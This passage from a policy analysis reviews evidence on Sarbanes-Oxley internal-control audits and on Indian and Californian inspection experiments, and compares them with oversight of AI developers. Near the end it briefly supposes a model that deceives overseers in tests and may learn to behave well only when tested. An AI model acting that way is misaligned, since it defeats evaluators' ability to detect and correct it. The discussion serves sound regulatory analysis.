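Companies complained loudly about the first audits of controls, which began in 2004, and the PCAOB replaced its audit standard in 2007. The new standard let auditors focus on the most important controls, scale the work to the company's size, and rely more on testing done by others. Most respondents to a large SEC survey said the changes had cut their costs by 25 percent or more a year. Coates and Srinivasan also cite research finding that audit fees fell on average and came to track each client's fraud risk more closely.

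Congress and the SEC meanwhile reduced the number of companies that needed an attestation. Most of the exemptions depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Companies with a float of $75 million or more begin to comply with all of section 404; smaller ones get a delay |
| 2007 | The PCAOB relaxes its audit standard; the smallest companies begin management assessments at the end of the year |
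| 2010 | Congress permanently exempts companies below $75 million from attestation |
| 2012 | Congress exempts most newly listed companies from attestation for up to five years |
| 2020 | The SEC exempts most companies with revenue below $100 million, if their float is below $700 million |
| 2026 | The SEC proposes to require attestation only above $2 billion |

Management's own assessment survived all of this, and every public company must still publish one.

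### Why researchers needed a threshold

A simple comparison of companies before and after 2002 cannot isolate the Act's effects. The technology bubble burst in 2000, a recession and the attacks of September 11 followed in 2001, and the stock exchanges changed their own rules at about the same time as Congress. If companies invested less in 2004 than in 1999, any of these could be the reason. Researchers also could not compare large American companies that complied with large ones that did not, because the law covered all of them.

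Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010) instead compared American firms with British and Canadian ones and concluded that the Act had discouraged investment and risk-taking. Albuquerque and Zhu (2018), in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, repeated the comparison and found that the decline had started in 1999, three years before the Act passed.

Companies just below the $75 million threshold were a better control group. A company with a float of $80 million had to comply in 2004 and one with $70 million did not, but both faced the same recession and stock exchange rules. Researchers use such a threshold in two main ways. In a regression discontinuity, they check whether an outcome such as audit fees jumps at the threshold. In a difference-in-differences comparison, they measure how much each group changed over time and subtract one change from the other.

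Subtracting the change at exempt firms can reverse the apparent effect of a rule. Suppose complying firms cut investment from 10 percent of their assets to 8 percent, while exempt firms just below the threshold cut theirs from 10 percent to 7. Complying firms would probably have cut investment by three percentage points without the rule, so its estimated effect is an increase of one point. Looking only at the complying firms would suggest that the rule reduced investment by two points.

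Companies can bias this comparison by choosing which side of the threshold they fall on. A firm that knows about the threshold might buy back shares to stay under it, and firms that do so may differ from those that don't. Albuquerque and Zhu avoided this problem by sorting firms by their float in 2002, before anyone knew where the threshold would be.

### Accounts, investment and patents near $75 million

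The threshold studies give fairly good evidence that section 404 changed how small companies kept their books. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared American firms on either side of the $75 million threshold. It also used foreign firms with American listings. Those below $700 million could delay the auditor's attestation, which helps separate the effect of the attestation from that of management's own assessment. Iliev found that section 404 made reported earnings more conservative.

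Earnings depend partly on accruals, entries that record income and costs before any cash moves. Many accruals are estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, and a manager who wants a good year can make them too optimistic. More conservative earnings suggest that the program affected the people who made these estimates. If section 404 had produced only paperwork, complying and exempt firms should have kept similar accounts. Conservative accounts aren't necessarily accurate, though, since a company can also mislead investors by exaggerating its bad debts.

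Iliev also found that compliance cost small firms enough to reduce their market value on balance. This counts heavily against the rule for those firms in its expensive first years. But a share price reflects only what shareholders expect to gain or lose. If better controls at one company made investors more willing to trust others, that company's share price would not include the benefit to the others.

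Many critics had also feared that executives would avoid risky projects that might strain the company's controls and force it to disclose a weakness. Albuquerque and Zhu tested this on 455 small firms from 2002 to 2005, comparing firms that were just above the $75 million threshold in 2002 with firms that stayed below it through 2004. Total investment, meaning capital spending plus research and development, rose more at the firms that had to comply. These firms didn't hoard cash, and their share prices didn't show the drop in volatility one would expect if managers had turned cautious. Banks also gave them larger loans and asked for less collateral.

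The evidence on innovation is less encouraging. *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* used the same $75 million threshold and found that firms subject to section 404 obtained significantly fewer patents, and fewer citations to their patents, than exempt firms.

Both results could be true. Companies might have kept their research budgets but got fewer patents from them, perhaps because managers were distracted. Patents also often come years after the research spending, and Albuquerque and Zhu's data end in 2005, only a year after the first firms complied. The two studies agree that litigation risk made the rule's effects worse. They disagree about firms that had trouble raising money, which invested more after complying in one study and had the larger drop in patents in the other. That conflict is hard to explain and is a reason not to put much weight on either result for innovation.

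Evidence on the youngest companies comes mainly from the 2012 exemption. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reviewed this research in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). One study it cites found that lower compliance costs allowed companies to invest more in research and development. However, the 2012 law also let new companies disclose less about executive pay, publish two years of audited accounts instead of three, and sound out investors before listing. Research on these changes combined can't isolate the effect of the attestation exemption.

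### Removing the auditor in 2020

The early studies mostly compared firms that complied with all of section 404 with firms that complied with none of it, so they estimate the combined effect of management's assessment and the auditor's attestation. The SEC's 2020 exemption allows a test of the attestation alone, because newly exempt companies no longer needed one but still had to assess their own controls.

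*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2024) compared companies just under the $100 million revenue limit with companies just over it, before and after the change. It found no evidence that the exempt companies disclosed more material weaknesses, made more misstatements or reported more abnormal accruals. Few of the exempt companies voluntarily paid for an audit of controls, so most apparently thought it was not worth the money.

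These results may mean that by 2020 attestation had become paperwork, at least for companies with little revenue. Or the earlier audits may have had lasting effects. An exempt company that had spent years building controls under audit would not dismantle them as soon as the audits stopped, so any damage might take a decade to appear. The measures are also imperfect, because a company without an auditor may fail to notice or disclose its weaknesses. McCallen and colleagues partly guard against this by looking at misstatements, but those can also go undiscovered.

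Simple error rates are also inconclusive. GAO reports SEC figures on material restatements, which correct significant errors in published accounts. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5 percent of the small exempt companies restated each year, compared with 2.7 percent of mid-sized companies that needed an attestation. The rate was 4 percent among newly listed companies, which were also exempt, and 1.5 percent among the largest companies. Newly listed companies are usually younger, and young companies probably make more accounting mistakes with or without an auditor's opinion on their controls.

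GAO also examined a sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Among exempt companies, 73 percent (41 of 56) cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59 percent (26 of 44) of companies that had to have an attestation. GAO warns that the sample cannot be generalized to all public companies. Every company in it had also restated its accounts, so the figures cannot show whether an exemption makes a restatement more likely. They do suggest that weak controls and wrong accounts tend to occur together, as one would expect if the controls section 404 covers are the ones that matter.

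### What compliance costs

The cost of attestation is hard to isolate because auditors examine a company's controls and accounts together and charge one fee. GAO therefore measured how total audit fees changed when companies lost their exemption. Among 98 sampled companies that lost it between 2020 and 2022, the median fee increase in the year of the change was $219,000, or 13 percent. That increase probably understates the full cost, because fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, and GAO heard that some companies pay for a trial run before the requirement applies. In a separate calculation that accounted for revenue, GAO found that costs were 19 percent higher for companies that needed an attestation. These estimates apply only to the sampled companies.

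The jump in fees seems to have been much larger at first. GAO cites a study in which fees rose by more than 50 percent for companies that became subject to attestation between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8 percent for companies already subject to it. The early and later estimates come from different samples and methods, but the decline fits what companies said about the relaxed 2007 standard.

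Some companies told GAO that costs had since gradually risen again. One audit committee member said auditors' hours testing the company's controls had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and audit fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's changing demands. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. Both accounts could be partly right, because if inspectors criticize auditors for thin documentation, auditors will collect more of it from every client even if the standard stays the same. GAO had no data on whether the additional hours caught more errors.

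Larger companies pay more in total but far less in proportion to their size. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, companies with more than $10 billion in revenue spent an average of about $1.8 million a year on internal compliance work, excluding auditor fees, which is less than 0.02 percent of their revenue. By contrast, one biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

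### From small companies to the largest

A threshold study estimates a rule's effect on companies near the threshold. A company with $80 million in public float resembles one with $70 million, so the comparison is convincing for companies of that size. The comparison can't be used to estimate what section 404 did at General Electric or Microsoft, because no similar companies were exempt. The largest companies are the closest counterparts to the developers that AI laws cover.

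Albuquerque and Zhu argue that their finding also applies to large firms. Small firms bear the heaviest burden relative to their size, so if the rule didn't reduce investment there, it probably didn't at large firms either. This is a sensible argument about costs, but it doesn't work for benefits. The Act would have improved little at a large company that already had decent controls before 2002, but it could have improved a great deal at one with hundreds of subsidiaries whose books nobody at headquarters fully understood. Results from firms near $75 million do little to show which description fits large companies.

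Share prices give indirect evidence on a wider range of companies. *Investor Perceptions of Government Deregulation* (2020) found that stock investors reacted negatively to the announcements that led to the relaxed rules of 2007. This seems to contradict Iliev's finding that compliance reduced the value of small firms, but investors may have thought the full rules worthwhile for most companies and too expensive for the smallest. Results of this kind are also uncertain, because other news on the same days affects share prices.

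### An unsettled verdict

After reviewing a decade of research, Coates and Srinivasan declined to say whether the Act had done more good than harm. Financial reporting seemed to have improved since 2002, but the evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak. Research on indirect costs, such as reduced risk-taking, was inconclusive. They judged that the benefits and indirect costs were at least ten times harder to estimate than the direct costs, and perhaps impossible to measure with much precision. As a result, scholars who had started out for or against the Act had little reason to change their minds, and critics could always cite the cost of audits.

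Later work has not changed this conclusion. GAO searched for research published from 2013 through 2024 and again found clear savings from exemptions and some loss of investor confidence. It did not calculate a net effect, and it could not determine whether the 2012 exemptions had led more companies to go public, one of their main purposes. McCallen and colleagues weakened the case for attestation at companies with low revenue, but their study provides little evidence about larger companies and does not test management's own assessment.

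Although the question is not settled, the SEC proposed in May 2026 to limit attestation to a single class of large companies (*Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*, 2026). According to the law firm Cleary (2026), the proposal would raise the float threshold for that class from $700 million to $2 billion and keep newly public companies out of it for five years.

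George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, calculated in a letter to the SEC that about 1,600 companies, or 58 percent of those that now need an attestation, would no longer need one. Georgiev (2026) objected that many of them are not small. GE Vernova, a General Electric spinoff, has a public float of $144 billion and would be exempt because it has not reported separately for long enough. The SEC estimates, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, that the companies still fully covered would account for 93.5 percent of all public float. Both estimates can be correct because a few very large companies make up most of the market.

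Accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. That is about $250,000 for each of Georgiev's 1,600 companies, close to the increase that GAO measured when companies lost their exemption. The PCAOB would continue under the proposal. In November the SEC approved amendments to the PCAOB's quality-control standard for audit firms, which takes effect on December 15, according to *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026).

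If the SEC adopts the proposal, researchers will for the first time be able to compare companies with and without attestation at around $2 billion in public float. But they would be studying companies that lost an auditor's opinion after years of having one, and companies that never had one might behave quite differently.

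## Sarbanes-Oxley: what changed inside firms and what stayed hidden

Threshold studies rely on published accounts, audit fees and share prices, which show little about daily work in an accounting department. Studies of companies that repaired weak controls, and surveys of the people who ran the programs, show more, and they suggest that section 404 did change that work. But most companies whose weak controls led to wrong accounts had earlier told investors that those controls were effective.

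### Companies that repaired their controls

A disclosed material weakness was usually a sign of real trouble. Coates and Srinivasan review research in which companies that disclosed one restated their accounts and lost their auditors more often than others, and had less qualified finance chiefs. Lenders applied the kind of outside pressure that Congress was counting on, by charging these companies more and relying less on their reported figures when writing loan terms.

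Feng, Li and McVay (2009), one of the studies in the review, found that companies with weak controls issued less precise forecasts. Managers forecast next quarter's profit from internal records of sales and stock, so if the warehouse count is wrong, the forecast probably will be too. Section 404 does not cover forecasts, so this finding is some evidence that controls affected how managers ran the business as well as what they filed.

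Companies that fixed weaknesses in their financial controls later reported more reliable earnings. The fixes tended to come with new managers and directors and a better-qualified finance chief. Cheng, Dhaliwal and Zhang (2013) found that these companies also invested more efficiently, meaning roughly that their spending was closer to what their opportunities justified.

All of these findings are associations. A better finance chief might improve both the controls and the investment decisions, with or without section 404. Companies also tend to fix their controls after a bad year, when their results would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. Coates and Srinivasan consider studies of specific disclosures more plausible evidence of causation than comparisons of all companies before and after 2002, because the disclosure studies link a change in behavior to a particular requirement. But companies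 decide when to fix their controls, and those that fix them quickly may be better managed in other ways.

An older banking rule, under which regulators required some banks to report on their internal controls from 1992, offers a partial check. Altamuro and Beatty (2010) found that the money banks set aside for bad loans then tracked their actual losses more closely. The Enron scandal cannot explain this change because it came almost a decade after the rule. The banks' earnings became less conservative, whereas Iliev found that section 404 made small companies' earnings more conservative. Both could be improvements if the banks had been too cautious and the small companies too optimistic, but neither result proves that they were.

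### What insiders reported

Surveys show in more detail what changed. *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Work* (Rittenberg and Miller, 2005) asked 171 internal audit heads and managers in fall 2004 which controls had improved as a direct result of the new rule. Almost 70 percent worked at companies with more than $1 billion in sales, a group the threshold studies could not cover.

Seventy-one percent said the audit committee had become more involved and knowledgeable. Sixty-two percent reported better controls over closing the books at year-end and unusual journal entries, an area WorldCom managers had used to manipulate earnings. Some companies restored basic safeguards, such as dividing duties between employees, that had eroded when they cut staff or merged departments.

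Only 6 percent reported improvements in how the company paid its managers. Rittenberg and Miller called this a serious omission because pay had been a motive in many of the frauds. The program seems to have changed the procedures around executives more than their incentives.

These respondents had a stake in the answer because section 404 had made internal auditors more important. The research foundation of their professional association published the survey, and Miller was a partner at the audit firm Deloitte. The respondents also answered before outside auditors had finished testing the controls, so some of the improvements may have looked less impressive a few months later.

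The SEC and GAO both surveyed companies about the effects of section 404. The SEC's survey (2009) covered the whole section, while GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) covered only the auditor's attestation.

| | SEC survey, 2008–2009 | GAO survey, 2013 report |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked | 8,215 | 746 |
| Companies that answered | 2,907 | 195 |
| Response rate | 35% | 25%, weighted |
| Saw a better control structure | 73% | 80% |
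| Saw more confidence in controls on the audit committee | 71% | 73% |
| Saw better financial reporting | 49% | 53% |
| Saw a better ability to prevent and detect fraud | 48% | 46% |
| Had more confidence in other companies' reports | 40% | 52% |

The SEC survey is more reliable than GAO's percentages, which have margins of error of up to 15 points. Its response rate was 48 percent among companies with audited controls, compared with about 5 percent or less in earlier surveys on the Act's costs. Companies that did not respond were on average smaller and less profitable, but most of these differences shrank or disappeared among companies with audited controls. SEC staff also chose 500 companies at random for a reminder call, and those that answered after a call gave much the same answers as the rest.

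Many executives who saw benefits still thought the costs were too high. In GAO's survey, 57 percent said the costs of attestation outweighed the benefits, and 16 percent said the reverse. *Economic effects of SOX Section 404 compliance* (Alexander, Bauguess and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 2,901 responses to the SEC survey and reached a similar conclusion about section 404 as a whole. Respondents were more favorable if their companies had an attestation, had complied for longer or had repaired a material weakness. The program may have had the most effect at these companies, but people who have spent years and a lot of money on a program may also want to believe it worked.

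Executives who wanted a lighter rule had reason to exaggerate its burden, since in late 2008 the SEC had still not decided whether small companies would need an auditor's attestation. Others had signed statements that their controls worked and were unlikely to tell their regulator that the exercise was useless. Nobody could count the errors that better controls had prevented.

Companies also mostly judged the rule by its effect on them, not on the market. In GAO's survey, 52 percent had more confidence in other companies' reports because of attestation, but only 30 percent thought it had raised investors' confidence in their own. Since so many companies trusted other companies' reports more, some were probably underestimating how much their own reports were trusted. The SEC's staff also interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other users of accounts, who generally thought that managers fixed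 problems sooner because they had to disclose them, a benefit these users got without paying for the audits.

In the SEC survey, the share of companies that saw better controls was 24 percentage points higher than the share that saw better financial reporting. This is roughly what we would expect from means-ends decoupling, in which companies improve their procedures without improving their accounts. But many of these companies may already have had accurate accounts.

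### Weaknesses that companies did not report

Surveys cannot detect a problem that executives are hiding or have not found. To find such problems, Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts and had weak controls at the time of the original errors. They read the control reports that had accompanied the wrong accounts. Only 32.4 percent of the companies had reported a material weakness. The rest had called their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed.

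GAO's 2025 review cites two studies with similar results. In one, auditors had warned of bad controls at 34 percent of a sample of companies that later restated their financial statements. In the other, which covered 127 fraud cases, auditors had reported material weaknesses in 28 percent of the cases before the fraud came to light. Companies disclose weaknesses much more often once an error is public. Of the control reports issued within a year of announcing a material restatement, 97 percent disclosed at least one material weakness, according to another report that GAO cites.

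These figures exaggerate how often companies stay silent, because a company that reports a weakness and fixes it in time may never need to restate. Suppose 100 companies have a serious weakness and 60 report it. Most of the 60 fix it and only 10 later restate, while 20 of the 40 silent companies do. A researcher who studied only the 30 restating companies would find that a third had reported their weakness, although 60 percent of all the companies had. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses did not lead to restatements.

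Auditors' warnings were still informative. In the study with the 34 percent figure, only about 6 percent of the companies with reliable accounts had received a warning. The sample was only 106 companies, but it suggests that auditors missed many bad controls and seldom raised false alarms.

Some companies that failed to report weaknesses may not have known about them, but incentives seem to have played a part too. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they were larger, needed outside capital, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. Weaknesses may be harder to find in large companies because they are complicated, but needing outside capital doesn't obviously make them harder to find. Reporting was more common after a change of managers or auditors, perhaps because newcomers could blame their predecessors.

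The company had means-ends decoupling if managers and auditors ran all the required tests but missed the weakness, and policy-practice decoupling if managers knew about the weakness and signed anyway.

The share of weak companies that reported their weaknesses also fell over time. According to Coates and Srinivasan, auditors gave adverse opinions on the controls of 16.9 percent of companies in 2005 and 2.4 percent in 2010. Rice and Weber's results suggest that at least part of this decline came from companies and auditors reporting existing weaknesses less often, rather than from companies fixing them.

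### The price of candor

Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later studied whether companies faced consequences for failing to report weak controls. They examined 659 companies that restated their financial statements between late 2004 and 2010, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not. Of those 525, 314 acknowledged when they restated that their controls had been weak.

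Companies that had reported a weakness were about 6 percent more likely to face SEC enforcement than companies that had stayed silent, 5 to 10 percent more likely to face a class action and 15 to 26 percent more likely to replace a top executive. The comparisons accounted for the size of the error, how long it had lasted and the share price reaction. The pattern held even in cases with evidence of intentional misstatement. The researchers' explanation is that executives who have reported a weakness cannot easily claim later that they did not know about it.

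The companies that reported weaknesses may have had worse problems in ways the researchers could not measure. A company that reports and repairs a weakness may also never have to restate, and the study leaves out this benefit, which may be the main reward for candor. But executives deciding what to report don't know whether an error will surface, and this research gives them a reason to keep quiet if they expect it might.

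AI developers could face the same problem. Suppose the invented developer's safety team writes in its March report that its tests for deception are unreliable. If the model deceives a customer in June, a lawyer can quote the report to show that the company knew about the unreliable tests. A vaguer report would have reduced that legal risk, but it would also have been less useful to everyone outside the company.

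Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that small companies exempt from auditor attestation of their internal controls saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of them reported that their controls were effective when they were not, and the weaknesses they left unrepaired reduced operating performance by $719 million, almost twice the savings. Investors learned of these weaknesses late, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

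Adding the last two figures together would overstate the harm, because a delayed fall in the share price mostly moves losses from people who sold early to people who bought too late. The performance estimate is more important, but it depends on inferring which companies had undisclosed weaknesses. McCallen and colleagues found no such deterioration after the 2020 exemption, though earlier audits may have had lasting effects.

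### From accounting entries to business decisions

Companies can manipulate their earnings without breaking any accounting rule. Suppose a company is $2 million short of its profit target in December. Before the Act, its finance chief might have made up the difference by assuming that fewer customers would fail to pay. An auditor now wants evidence for that assumption, so the finance chief cancels a $2 million advertising campaign instead. The accounts are accurate and the controls have worked. But if the campaign would have added $3 million to the next year's profit, shareholders are worse off than they would have been with the false estimate.

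Real earnings management is the use of business decisions, rather than accounting entries, to manipulate reported earnings. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), whose study Coates and Srinivasan review, found that manipulation through accounting entries grew steadily from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed in 2002, then fell significantly. Real earnings management had been declining before the Act and rose after it. Companies that only just met an earnings target after the Act also relied less on accounting entries and more on business decisions than similar companies had before it.

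The shift offset only part of the improvement, and other studies still point to better accounting overall. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the Act caused the shift. But managers who face closer checks on one way of meeting a target will plausibly use another if their pay still depends on the target. Rittenberg and Miller's respondents had seen almost no change in pay.

### Companies that report weak controls every year

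Some companies disclose weaknesses in their controls without fixing them. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, a review of twenty years of filings, found that 76 percent of the fiscal 2025 reports in which managers called their controls ineffective came from companies that had done so before, the highest share in the series. Insufficient accounting staff and training appeared in 83.6 percent of these reports. Section 404 requires companies to disclose weaknesses but not to fix them, so a small company may find it cheaper to keep reporting a weakness than to hire two more accountants.

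The share of repeat adverse reports can reach a record without companies getting worse at making repairs, because it also rises when fewer companies file their first. Suppose 60 companies repeat an adverse report one year and 40 file their first. If the 60 stay the same while first-time reports fall to 19, the share of repeats rises from 60 to 76 percent. Something similar seems to have happened recently, because many newly listed companies with weak controls left the market. The record share does show that a stable group of companies has complied with the disclosure rule for years without achieving its purpose.

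Adverse reports came from 37.3 percent of companies in the smallest size class and 3.8 percent of those in the largest. Big companies can afford more accountants, so most of the gap probably reflects their better controls. But Rice and Weber found that larger companies were less likely to report the weaknesses they had, so the true gap may be narrower.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like the large companies in these studies, frontier AI developers have money to hire staff. Most also need outside capital, which Rice and Weber associated with not reporting existing control weaknesses. But AI safety work is very different from work on financial controls.

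| | Financial controls | AI risk programs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of correctness | Shared accounting rules | Mostly thresholds and tests that each developer chooses |
| Later check | Restatements | Incidents in use, with narrow reporting duties |
| Outside checkers | A large audit profession under PCAOB inspection | A young field of evaluators, with few mandatory audits |
| Named executives | The chief executive and finance chief certify the accounts and controls | SB 53 fines the company and requires no personal certification |
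| Pace of change | An audit standard in place since 2007 | New models within months |

An agreed standard lets an auditor tell a company that it is wrong. Accountants argue about estimates, but they agree on what it means for a customer to owe $10,000. Safety researchers have no comparable agreement on how much testing is enough to show that a model is safe to release, and the tests may not measure what they are supposed to.

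In the Sarbanes-Oxley research, restatements exposed wrong accounts and let Rice and Weber identify the companies that had wrongly reported effective controls. AI has no routine equivalent. A customer's failure to pay can reveal an error in a company's accounts, but a developer could underestimate a model's chance of causing a catastrophe by a factor of a hundred and see nothing go wrong for years. Researchers would therefore struggle to repeat Rice and Weber's study on AI developers, and a developer has less reason to fear that someone will discover what it failed to report.

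An audit profession may be easier to build than a standard of correctness. According to a study that Coates and Srinivasan review, auditors uncovered about 24 percent of known corporate frauds after the Act, up from 6 percent before. That improvement came from an old profession with a new regulator, while AI evaluators have to invent many of their methods for a fast-changing technology.

Personal liability is the easiest of these features for legislators to copy, since a law could require a chief executive to sign the risk report. But the accounting evidence gives little reason to expect much from a signature alone. The companies in Rice and Weber's sample filed their clean reports when executives had to certify their controls. Executives would probably sign even more readily if the standard were vague.

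Sarbanes-Oxley's failures are relevant to AI even though bookkeeping is a settled craft and alignment is an unsolved research problem. That difference is a good reason not to use the law's dollar figures and response rates to predict what will happen at AI developers. But many companies hid or missed serious weaknesses despite having shared rules, trained auditors and executives who faced personal liability. AI laws currently offer less of all three, so it would be surprising if they led developers to report their weaknesses more fully.

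Besides employing many safety researchers who believe in the work, AI developers have the advantage that evaluators can rerun a test on a stored copy of a model, which auditors cannot do with last year's sales. This could make hidden problems easier to find, but SB 53 does not require developers to give outsiders a copy to test.

The findings about incentives should therefore carry over best. Developers will have reasons to describe their weaknesses vaguely, and if a law covers public releases more closely than internal use, they may shift some risky activity to internal use. The improvements in routine work should also carry over for concrete tasks, such as limiting who can copy model weights or keeping complete logs of what agents do. These controls resemble separating the employee who approves an invoice from the one who pays it.

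Of Sarbanes-Oxley's benefits, those from repair carry over least to AI. A company that finds one employee doing two jobs that should be separate knows how to fix the problem, and an auditor can confirm that it has. A developer that finds its model deceiving overseers in one test out of fifty may have no reliable fix. If it retrains the model until the deception disappears from the test, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to behave well only in similar tests.

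## Experiments and outcome studies on audits, inspections and required plans

Sarbanes-Oxley put a new body in charge of overseeing auditors, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so researchers could not observe what the same auditors would report if someone else hired them. The environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat let a group of economists test this.

### Auditors the factories did not choose

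Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sends its report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards are strict on paper. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose certification. A factory that files no report can lose its water and electricity.

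Hardly anyone believed the audit reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the board never followed up, but lost.

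The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. Under the new system, each factory had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places.

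In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges made similar surprise visits to factories under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 7 percent of readings for particles in boiler smoke were above the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent were. The false readings clustered just under the limit, presumably because a narrow pass looks less suspicious than a very low reading.

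| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra passes that auditors reported compared with the colleges, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

False passes fell by about 80 percent. The new system seems to have mattered more than the honesty of the auditors. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass when the factory was not their client.

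About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. This makes sense because a truthful audit mainly threatened the worst polluters. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was above ten times the limit.

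The pollution estimate is less certain than the finding on false reports. It depends partly on a few factories with extremely high readings, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1 percent of readings. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because those factories had long records of violations.

This trial can't show which part of the new system produced the results, because every treated factory got all the parts. Two non-randomized comparisons offer clues. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay, and auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a recent recheck. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors could take a higher fee and still invent readings if nobody rechecked them, while rechecks alone would still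 leave auditors with a reason to please the next client.

The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. They warned that results might weaken after two years, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to start changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, a research funder that supported the trial.

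### Where inspectors should go

The same economists ran a second experiment with the board at the same time to test whether more frequent government inspections would help (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate at a random group of factories and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

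The problem seems to have been where the extra inspectors went. When the board chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Random visits found fewer extreme violators. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the board had poor information about which factories were dirty, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

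The two trials' findings are consistent. Honest audits gave the board better information about factories, while additional random inspections mostly increased the number of visits. Random selection was useful for checking auditors because they could not predict which readings the colleges would repeat, but it was a poor way to choose factories to inspect when officials already had some idea which ones had problems.

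An AI regulator with half a dozen companies to watch can visit all of them, so its main decision is where to look inside each one. An evaluator who must work through a fixed list of tests resembles the random inspector in Gujarat, while one who can set the list aside and ask for the logs of a particular internal agent can follow up on what officials already suspect. That freedom also makes it easier to favor a friendly company or harass an unpopular one, which is a reason to have someone else recheck a random sample of the evaluator's work.

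### Random safety inspections in California

Random inspections had a much larger effect on workplace safety in California. The effect of inspections is usually hard to measure because inspectors often visit a workplace just after an accident. Injury rates tend to fall after a spike anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the benefit of an inspection.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar eligible workplaces that were not chosen. In testimony to a House subcommittee under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and injury costs by 26 percent. The decline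 lasted for at least five years, the longest period studied. Because costs fell more than injuries, the inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular, although a few expensive claims can change an average like this substantially.

The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed the companies. Of the inspected firms, 4.4 percent did not survive until 2006, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Employment and payroll did not fall detectably. The sales estimate is too imprecise to be very reassuring, since the data are compatible with anything from an 8 percent fall to a 9 percent rise.

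The studies do not settle why random inspections worked in California and hardly at all in Gujarat, but the employers' own interests may be part of the answer. Workplaces in the California sample averaged about $25,000 a year in workers' compensation costs, so a 26 percent reduction was worth about $6,600 a year to the employer or its insurer. An employer could therefore profit from fixing an unguarded blade that an inspector pointed out, whereas a factory in Gujarat gains very little by keeping dye out of a river. The extra visits in Gujarat also came on top of an existing inspection program, while the California study compared workplaces that got a random inspection with ones that did not.

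Coglianese and Lazer's theory of required planning would predict this difference. For the same reason, an AI developer would probably be happier with an inspector who found that contractors could copy its model weights than with one who found that one of its popular models gives slightly too much help with dangerous biology.

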